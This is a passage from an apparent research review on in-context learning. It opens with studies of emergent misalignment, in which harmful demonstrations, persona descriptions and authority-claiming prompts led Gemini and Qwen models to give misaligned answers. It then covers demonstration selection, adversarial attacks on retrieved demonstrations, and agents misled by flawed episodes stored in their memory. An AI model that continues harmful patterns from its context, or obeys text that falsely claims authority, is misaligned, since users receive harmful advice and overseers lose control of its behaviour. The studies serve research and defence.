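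A description of a bad persona, with no examples, led Gemini to give misaligned answers 68.8% of the time for finance and 42.2% for sports. In the same experiment, eight demonstrations led to rates of 41.4% and 23.4%. Because a description is also an instruction, this result does not show that the model infers a persona from examples alone.

Nadaf ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on identical answers, preceded by instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and derived a small set of "persona" directions from the difference between the model's internal vectors in the two cases. Removing these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Because the directions came from prompts alone, prompts and fine-tuning seem able to act through the same representation.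 But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have blocked more than the spread to other topics.

Two of Liu and colleagues' results fit the persona account poorly. Under that account, each additional bad example should make a bad character more probable, as in the belief curves that Bigelow and colleagues measured. But among coherent answers, Gemini's rate for finance fell from about 40% with two to eight demonstrations to 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. This test used only one set of examples, so their content or the length of the prompt could have caused the decline.

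The other problem is that the assistant's own earlier turns, which should be the best evidence about its character, led to misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time when the final message was neutral. Demonstrations written out as text led to rates above 50% on the same questions. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the wording of the neutral message may account for some of the difference.

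Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment from fine-tuning is not a switch to a generally evil persona. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, answers were more harmful when the question's internal representation was closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and harm. In models given eight demonstrations of openly evil answers instead of fine-tuning, the correlation was +0.43. This is weak evidence about demonstrations, because the distance was apparently still measured from the insecure code, which these models were never given. Questions far from the code may have been closer to the demonstrations, which answered general questions. A fairer test would measure the distance from the demonstrations.

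**Continuing a pattern.** Liu and colleagues propose that harmful text supplies a behaviour and the form of the prompt signals that the model should continue it. This fits the contrast between demonstrations and documents better than the other explanations do, and it correctly predicts that safe text with the same instruction leads to safe answers. It does not easily explain the results with neutral assistant turns, which also give the model a series of questions and answers to continue. It also does not explain why a model asked about a new subject would continue the recklessness instead of just the topic or the sentence length. To continue the recklessness, a model must first represent the answers as reckless, which makes this explanation similar to the persona one.

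Results from fine-tuning are partly similar. Vetter and colleagues saw little coherent misalignment in models trained on human-written web documents about villains and domination. Training on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same documents raised the rate to as much as 10.8%. The layout alone cannot explain the difference, because the researchers had also formatted the human-written documents as replies to a user's question. But in *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained only on third-person stories about human characters took on some of those characters' traits, so the failure of documents to change behaviour may be specific to documents in a prompt.

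**Safety against context.** Afonin and colleagues' explanation fits their finding that instructions to prioritise the context strengthen the effect. It also predicts that a more authoritative instruction can reverse the effect. Liu and colleagues tested this with prompts that told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, some of which falsely claimed special authority. Gemini gave misaligned answers to these prompts 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message identified the harmful text as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to 0 out of 105 in all four conditions. The message changed both the priority of the instructions and the apparent source of the text, so the pattern account also predicts this result.

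The conflict account could explain why some models are immune if those models have stronger safety training, but nobody has measured the strength of that training independently of whether the model is immune. The account also needs a definition of following the context, because a model that treats a document as evidence is also following its context.

The three explanations overlap, and the behavioural results do not distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and found an internal direction that was more active when the model was asked to continue harmful behaviour. Weakening that direction reduced misaligned answers no more clearly than weakening control directions did, and strengthening it did not produce such answers. The direction is therefore associated with the request to continue harmful behaviour, but the experiments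 did not show that it causes misaligned answers.

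## Choosing and checking demonstrations for dependable use

Most methods for selecting prompt examples from a labelled pool are designed to raise accuracy on ordinary queries, and they often do. They may do less well when some labels are wrong or the queries change.

### Nearest neighbours of the query

One simple method builds a new prompt for every query. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, used these steps:

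1. A sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector, converts every input in the pool.
2. The encoder converts the query in the same way.
3. The k examples whose vectors lie closest to the query's vector go into the prompt with their labels.

On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten closest demonstrations and 31% with the ten farthest. On IMDB film reviews, three random demonstrations from SST-2 gave 88.0% accuracy on average, and the three closest gave 92.0%.

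GPT-3 can't have gained those four points by copying its neighbours' labels, because a majority vote among the three labels was right only 50.2% of the time. When an encoder trained to recognise sentiment chose the neighbours, the vote alone scored 92.5%, and GPT-3 scored 93.4% with the same neighbours. A good retriever can therefore do most of the classification itself, as in Mishra and colleagues' test on reports of political violence. In such cases, mislabelled examples in the pool are likely to cause many errors.

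### A trained retriever

Texts that sound alike are not always helpful to each other. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a retriever on a language model's own probabilities. For each training example, with input x and correct output y, they first collected 50 candidates with outputs similar to y. They then gave each candidate e the score

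**s(e) = P(y | e, x)**

The score for a candidate demonstration e is the probability that the language model assigns to the right output when e is the only demonstration. The five highest-scoring candidates became positive training examples, and the five lowest-scoring became negative ones. Training adjusted two encoders, one for queries and one for demonstrations, so that a query's vector matched the vectors of helpful demonstrations. At test time, the retriever compares these vectors without running the language model on each candidate.

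One task was to turn commands such as "call Zoey's wife" into a formal notation. A model with 2.7 billion weights got 7.3% of them exactly right with random demonstrations, 52.9% with demonstrations that shared the most words with the query, and 64.2% with those chosen by the trained retriever. Scoring the candidates using the correct answer, which isn't available in real use, gave 71.6%. The retriever scores each candidate separately, so it may fill a prompt with near-duplicates.

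### Coverage of topics

Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, tried to avoid such duplicates. A small network estimates how much a query x needs each topic t and how well a demonstration d covers it. The model's accuracy without demonstrations, measured on the pool, shows how well it already knows the topic. The main part of a demonstration's score is

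**r(x, d) = Σ over t of need(x, t) · coverage(d, t) / knowledge(t)**

Suppose a restaurant review needs "service" at 0.8 and "dessert" at 0.5, and the model's knowledge of them is 0.9 and 0.5, respectively. A demonstration that fully covers service scores 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89, and one that fully covers dessert scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0, so the method picks the dessert example first. It then counts only new coverage. A second dessert example would add almost nothing, so it picks the service example next.

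These are some of the accuracies for an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights:

| Dataset | No demonstrations | Random | Nearest neighbours | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 64.7% | 63.5% | 65.6% | 68.6% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 58.3% | 59.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| MNLI (natural language inference) | 44.1% | 46.4% | 66.3% | 68.1% |

On the last two datasets, most of the improvement over random choice came from similarity, and topic coverage added about two points more.

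### Influence on accuracy

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, looked for one good set to use with every query. They tested many random prompts on a validation set and computed, for each example,

**influence = mean accuracy of prompts with the example − mean accuracy of prompts without it**

The examples with the highest influence form the final prompt. Influence resembles the usefulness of a demonstration, except that it averages over many sets of other examples instead of keeping one set fixed. Estimating it takes many model calls. With a pool of 400 examples, prompts of 16 and about 30 appearances per example, it requires 750 prompts. Testing each on 200 validation questions takes 150,000 model calls, but later queries need no further selection.

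For LLaMA-13B, prompts built from the most influential examples beat those built from the least influential by up to 16.3 points. The advantage over random choice was smaller and less consistent. With OPT-30B, using the most influential examples instead of random ones raised accuracy from 29.6% to 33.3% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 54.8% to 52.5% on a test of word meanings.

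### Average accuracy as the target

These methods optimise different quantities:

| Method | What it maximises | Same prompt for every query |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Similarity to the query | No |
| Trained retriever | Probability of the right output after one demonstration | No |
| Topic coverage | Coverage of topics that the query needs and the model knows poorly | No |
| Influence | Average validation accuracy | Yes |

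The first three quantities are proxies for accuracy, and the experiments evaluate all four methods mainly by average accuracy. Newer work often has a similar goal. In *PLR*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) state that they aim to maximize the expected score on a task. They repeatedly sample orderings of a fixed set of demonstrations, keep the best ones and sample more like them.

An example that raises accuracy by 2 points on nine prompts and lowers it by 15 on a tenth has an average effect of +0.3, so a method that ranks examples by average effect may still select it. Schoch and Ji's survey includes one exception to ranking by averages alone, Chang and Jia's search for stable pools, which also accounts for worst-case accuracy.

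The survey treats sensitivity to the choice, order and labels of demonstrations as settled, but other points remain in dispute. Similar demonstrations work better on some tasks and varied ones on others, and in one comparison no strategy was best on every dataset. Some studies found that accuracy stopped rising at four or eight demonstrations, while others saw gains up to 32 with better selection or ordering. Balanced labels did not consistently raise accuracy or make it less sensitive to order. On TREC, for 9 of 30 sets of four examples, even the best order did worse than a random baseline.

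### Retrieved demonstrations under attack

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, compared random demonstrations with ones from three retrievers. They used Llama-2-7B, eight demonstrations and six classification datasets. On unaltered data, the best retriever raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 83.2%. They measured attacks by

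**attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy**

A lower rate means that the attack does less damage. The table gives averages over the six datasets:

| What the attacker alters | Random demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The query's wording, mean of three attacks | 59.0% | 54.1–54.9% |
| The demonstrations' wording | 24.1% | 27.7–31.5% |
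| The demonstrations' labels | 88.8% | 88.9–91.2% |
| The labels, in a variant of that attack | 59.8% | 53.0–56.4% |
| Half the pool, replaced with irrelevant texts | 4.0% | 4.8–6.4% |

Retrieval helped when the attacker introduced typos or synonyms into the query, perhaps because similar examples made the meaning clearer, but these attacks still cut the model's accuracy by more than half. Retrieval made attacks on the demonstrations' wording more effective, which suggests that the model relied more on examples close to the query. Yu and colleagues put the overall rise in effectiveness for attacks on demonstrations at 2%, though retrieval reduced the damage from one of the two label attacks.

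Their proposed defence adds altered copies of examples to the pool, so that an altered query can retrieve demonstrations with similar alterations. They report that it lowered attack success by 15% without training the language model, but the defence requires knowing roughly what the attacks will look like.

### Calibration

Contextual calibration corrects a model's predictions using a meaningless query such as "N/A" and leaves the demonstrations unchanged. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with the largest GPT-3 model and four demonstrations, it raised accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 10.9 points to 1.3. On TREC with eight demonstrations, it raised accuracy from 45.6% to 66.9%, but the standard deviation also grew, from 4.0 points to 6.5.

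A meaningless query can introduce a bias of its own. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. If the sentence and the question are both "N/A", they match, so the model favours "yes". The paper instead averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled queries and divides each query's probabilities by that average.

Suppose a model gives four reviews a 95%, 85%, 65% and 55% probability of being positive. It calls all four positive. The averages are 75% for "positive" and 25% for "negative", so the corrected scores are:

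| Probability of "positive" | Score for "positive" | Score for "negative" | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 / 0.75 = 1.27 | 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20 | positive |
| 85% | 0.85 / 0.75 = 1.13 | 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60 | positive |
| 65% | 0.65 / 0.75 = 0.87 | 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.40 | negative |
| 55% | 0.55 / 0.75 = 0.73 | 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.80 | negative |

With two labels, this moves the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 75%. If all four reviews were favourable, the correction would create two errors, so it is risky when the true mix of labels is very uneven.

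A single correction also fits poorly when a retriever chooses different demonstrations for each query. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) estimates a new correction for each prompt. As the model reads the demonstrations, the method records the "surprise" of each label, −ln P(label), just before the label appears. A label's surprise is 2.3 nats at a probability of 10% and 0.1 nats at 90%. A small network, trained on labelled queries, turns the sequence of surprises into an adjustment for each label.

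Over eight datasets, this raised average accuracy by 4.59 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights and by 3.54 for one with 7 billion. Tan and colleagues also saw that these models were biased against the most recent label, which is consistent with the brake heads that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3. Calibration of any kind only shifts the balance between labels, so it can't teach the model the right rule if the demonstrations have led it to a wrong one.

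### Explanations in the demonstrations

A label alone does not show which feature of the input decided it. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) added a short explanation of the label to each of eight demonstrations. GPT-3.5 wrote these explanations after seeing one human-written example per label. The tested model also had to explain its own answer.

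Adding explanations to the demonstrations raised accuracy by over 6 points on average across five models and eight adversarial datasets, which were designed to make shortcuts fail in natural language inference and paraphrase recognition. The gain ranged from about 3.5 points for Llama 2 to 10 for GPT-3.5. Methods that retrieved relevant demonstrations did well on ordinary test sets but scored more than 8 points lower than adding explanations did on the adversarial ones.

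The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Explanations written entirely by people lowered the average score across all the test sets for three of the five models. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations without a human example, Llama 2's average fell from 60.3% to 48.1%. Part of the gain may come from the model's own written reasoning rather than from the explanations in the prompt, so current reasoning models may benefit less.

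Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, extended the method by giving a reason for every possible label before the correct one. The model does the same for the query, then chooses. This beat both other kinds of prompt on six to eight of eight shifted datasets, depending on the model. In the paraphrase task, the demonstrations came from QQP, a set of ordinary question pairs, and PAWS was the shifted test:

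| Model and test set | Labels only | Reason for the right label | Reasons for every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, PAWS | 65.2% | 63.8% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o, QQP | 83.7% | 82.8% | 78.9% |
| Phi-4, PAWS | 69.5% | 68.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4, QQP | 81.1% | 80.6% | 70.8% |

Both models did better on the shifted queries and worse on the familiar ones. Honda and Oka's explanation is that following the demonstrated pattern works well when queries resemble the demonstrations. The figures could also be similar if the models had only become more likely to answer "not a paraphrase", because PAWS pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Accuracy for each label would help distinguish these explanations.

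### More demonstrations

Additional demonstrations can make up for a badly worded prompt. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, proved this for an idealised Bayesian learner whose possible tasks produce distinguishable data. If two prompts contain the same N demonstrations but different instructions, then for large N

**difference in the answer's probability ≤ 2β · exp(−αN)**

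The constants α and β depend on the tasks. If α were 0.1, 20 more demonstrations would shrink the limit by 86%. The result holds even when the instructions are missing or are wrong in the same way throughout. For example, if "×" always stands for addition in a prompt, as in "4 × 5 → 9", its meaning becomes clear with enough demonstrations.

The proof does not cover prompts in which each demonstration has a different wrong instruction. Tong and colleagues tested this on addition with a large Qwen3 model and up to 50 demonstrations. They measured how strongly small changes to the sign would affect the output, not accuracy. As demonstrations accumulated, this sensitivity fell when "×" always stood for "+", but grew when the wrong sign varied at random.

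The examples also have to rule out other tasks the model could infer. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both capitals and largest cities, while "Australia → Sydney" fits only largest cities. On a task that linked countries to sports, the large Qwen model reached 20.2% accuracy with eight ambiguous demonstrations and 60.2% with eight that pointed to one rule. A prompt author who can anticipate a likely misreading should include an example that contradicts it. Adding more examples from the same pool may strengthen an accidental pattern, as with the length biases described earlier.

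### Stored episodes in agents

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, often saves its past work and retrieves similar episodes as demonstrations for new tasks. The agent wrote these demonstrations itself and may have made mistakes in them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output.

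They tested this with GPT-4o-mini in three agents, which queried health records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. Each began with 100 or 180 episodes and followed one of four rules for storing new ones:

| Rule for new episodes | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store none | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store all | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store those that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
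| Store only those that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every episode led to worse performance than storing no new ones. In the driving agent, replacing stored outputs with correct ones improved performance, and this improvement grew over time under the two looser storage rules. An error can spread when a bad episode misleads the agent on a later task and the agent stores that result too. If each bad episode leads to 0.8 new ones on average, it eventually produces four more in total, but if the average is above one, the errors keep multiplying.

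The strictest rule represents a human checker who always knows the right answer, so its scores are a best case, including those for deletion. Removing episodes that had often preceded poor results raised the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% with the strict check, but lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1% with a language model as the judge.

Many newer agents store summaries or general rules instead of whole episodes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that an error can then become part of a new rule, so deleting the original episode may not remove the error's influence. Sound advice can also mislead. In an example from *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), an agent in a simulated science laboratory follows a stored warning to interpret a light bulb's behaviour with caution, and after a correct reading it searches for faults in the circuit until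 time runs out.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 programming tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. Across five memory systems, it found 115 failures in which a stored solution had visibly shaped the mistake. The agent tended to apply the old solution without checking whether it suited the new task. Because the agent could already do these tasks without memory, this part of the study could detect harm from memory but not benefit.

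*The Compliance Trap* (2026) suggests checking separately whether a memory changes the agent's first action, whether it keeps affecting later ones, and whether the agent recovers from a mistake. An agent that follows bad advice once but soon corrects itself needs a different fix from one that keeps following it.

### A testing procedure

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends removing the context to see what it contributes, testing under shifted conditions, and reporting the worst excess error over a set of plausible shifts. For a prompt with demonstrations, this could work as follows:

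1. Measure accuracy with no demonstrations. Keep the instruction, the list of permitted labels and the scoring script the same, so that a gain in format does not pass for a gain in judgement. Count how many answers the demonstrations correct and how many they spoil.
2. Try at least five sets of demonstrations in five orders each. Use one group of queries to choose a prompt and another to report its accuracy.
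3. Give one demonstration a wrong label, and repeat this at each position. If a retriever chooses the demonstrations, corrupt a share of the pool instead. An agent needs the equivalent test with a flawed episode in its memory, as well as repeated runs without memory.
4. Change the inputs in ways that real use might, such as another source, another length or more negation. Keep the mix of labels fixed, or a change in label balance could look like an effect of the new inputs.
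5. Report the mean, the worst result and the number of prompts tried, with separate figures for each label.

The lowest-scoring prompt needs retesting on new queries to show how much of its deficit is real, because some of it will be bad luck. At 80% accuracy, a score from 500 queries has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If 25 equally good prompts were each tested on a different set of 500 queries, the lowest score would typically be about 3.5 points below the mean.

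Suppose the tests on restaurant reviews gave these invented results:

| Test | No demonstrations | One fixed set | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews, mean | 84% | 89% | 92% |
| Ordinary reviews, worst prompt | 84% | 86% | 88% |
| Wrong labels added | 84% | 87% | 79% |
| Reviews from another website | 80% | 81% | 76% |

Nearest neighbours would suit a restaurant that checks its labels and always receives the same kind of review. If nobody checks the labels, or if the source of the reviews may change, the fixed set is safer, though it scores three points lower under normal conditions.
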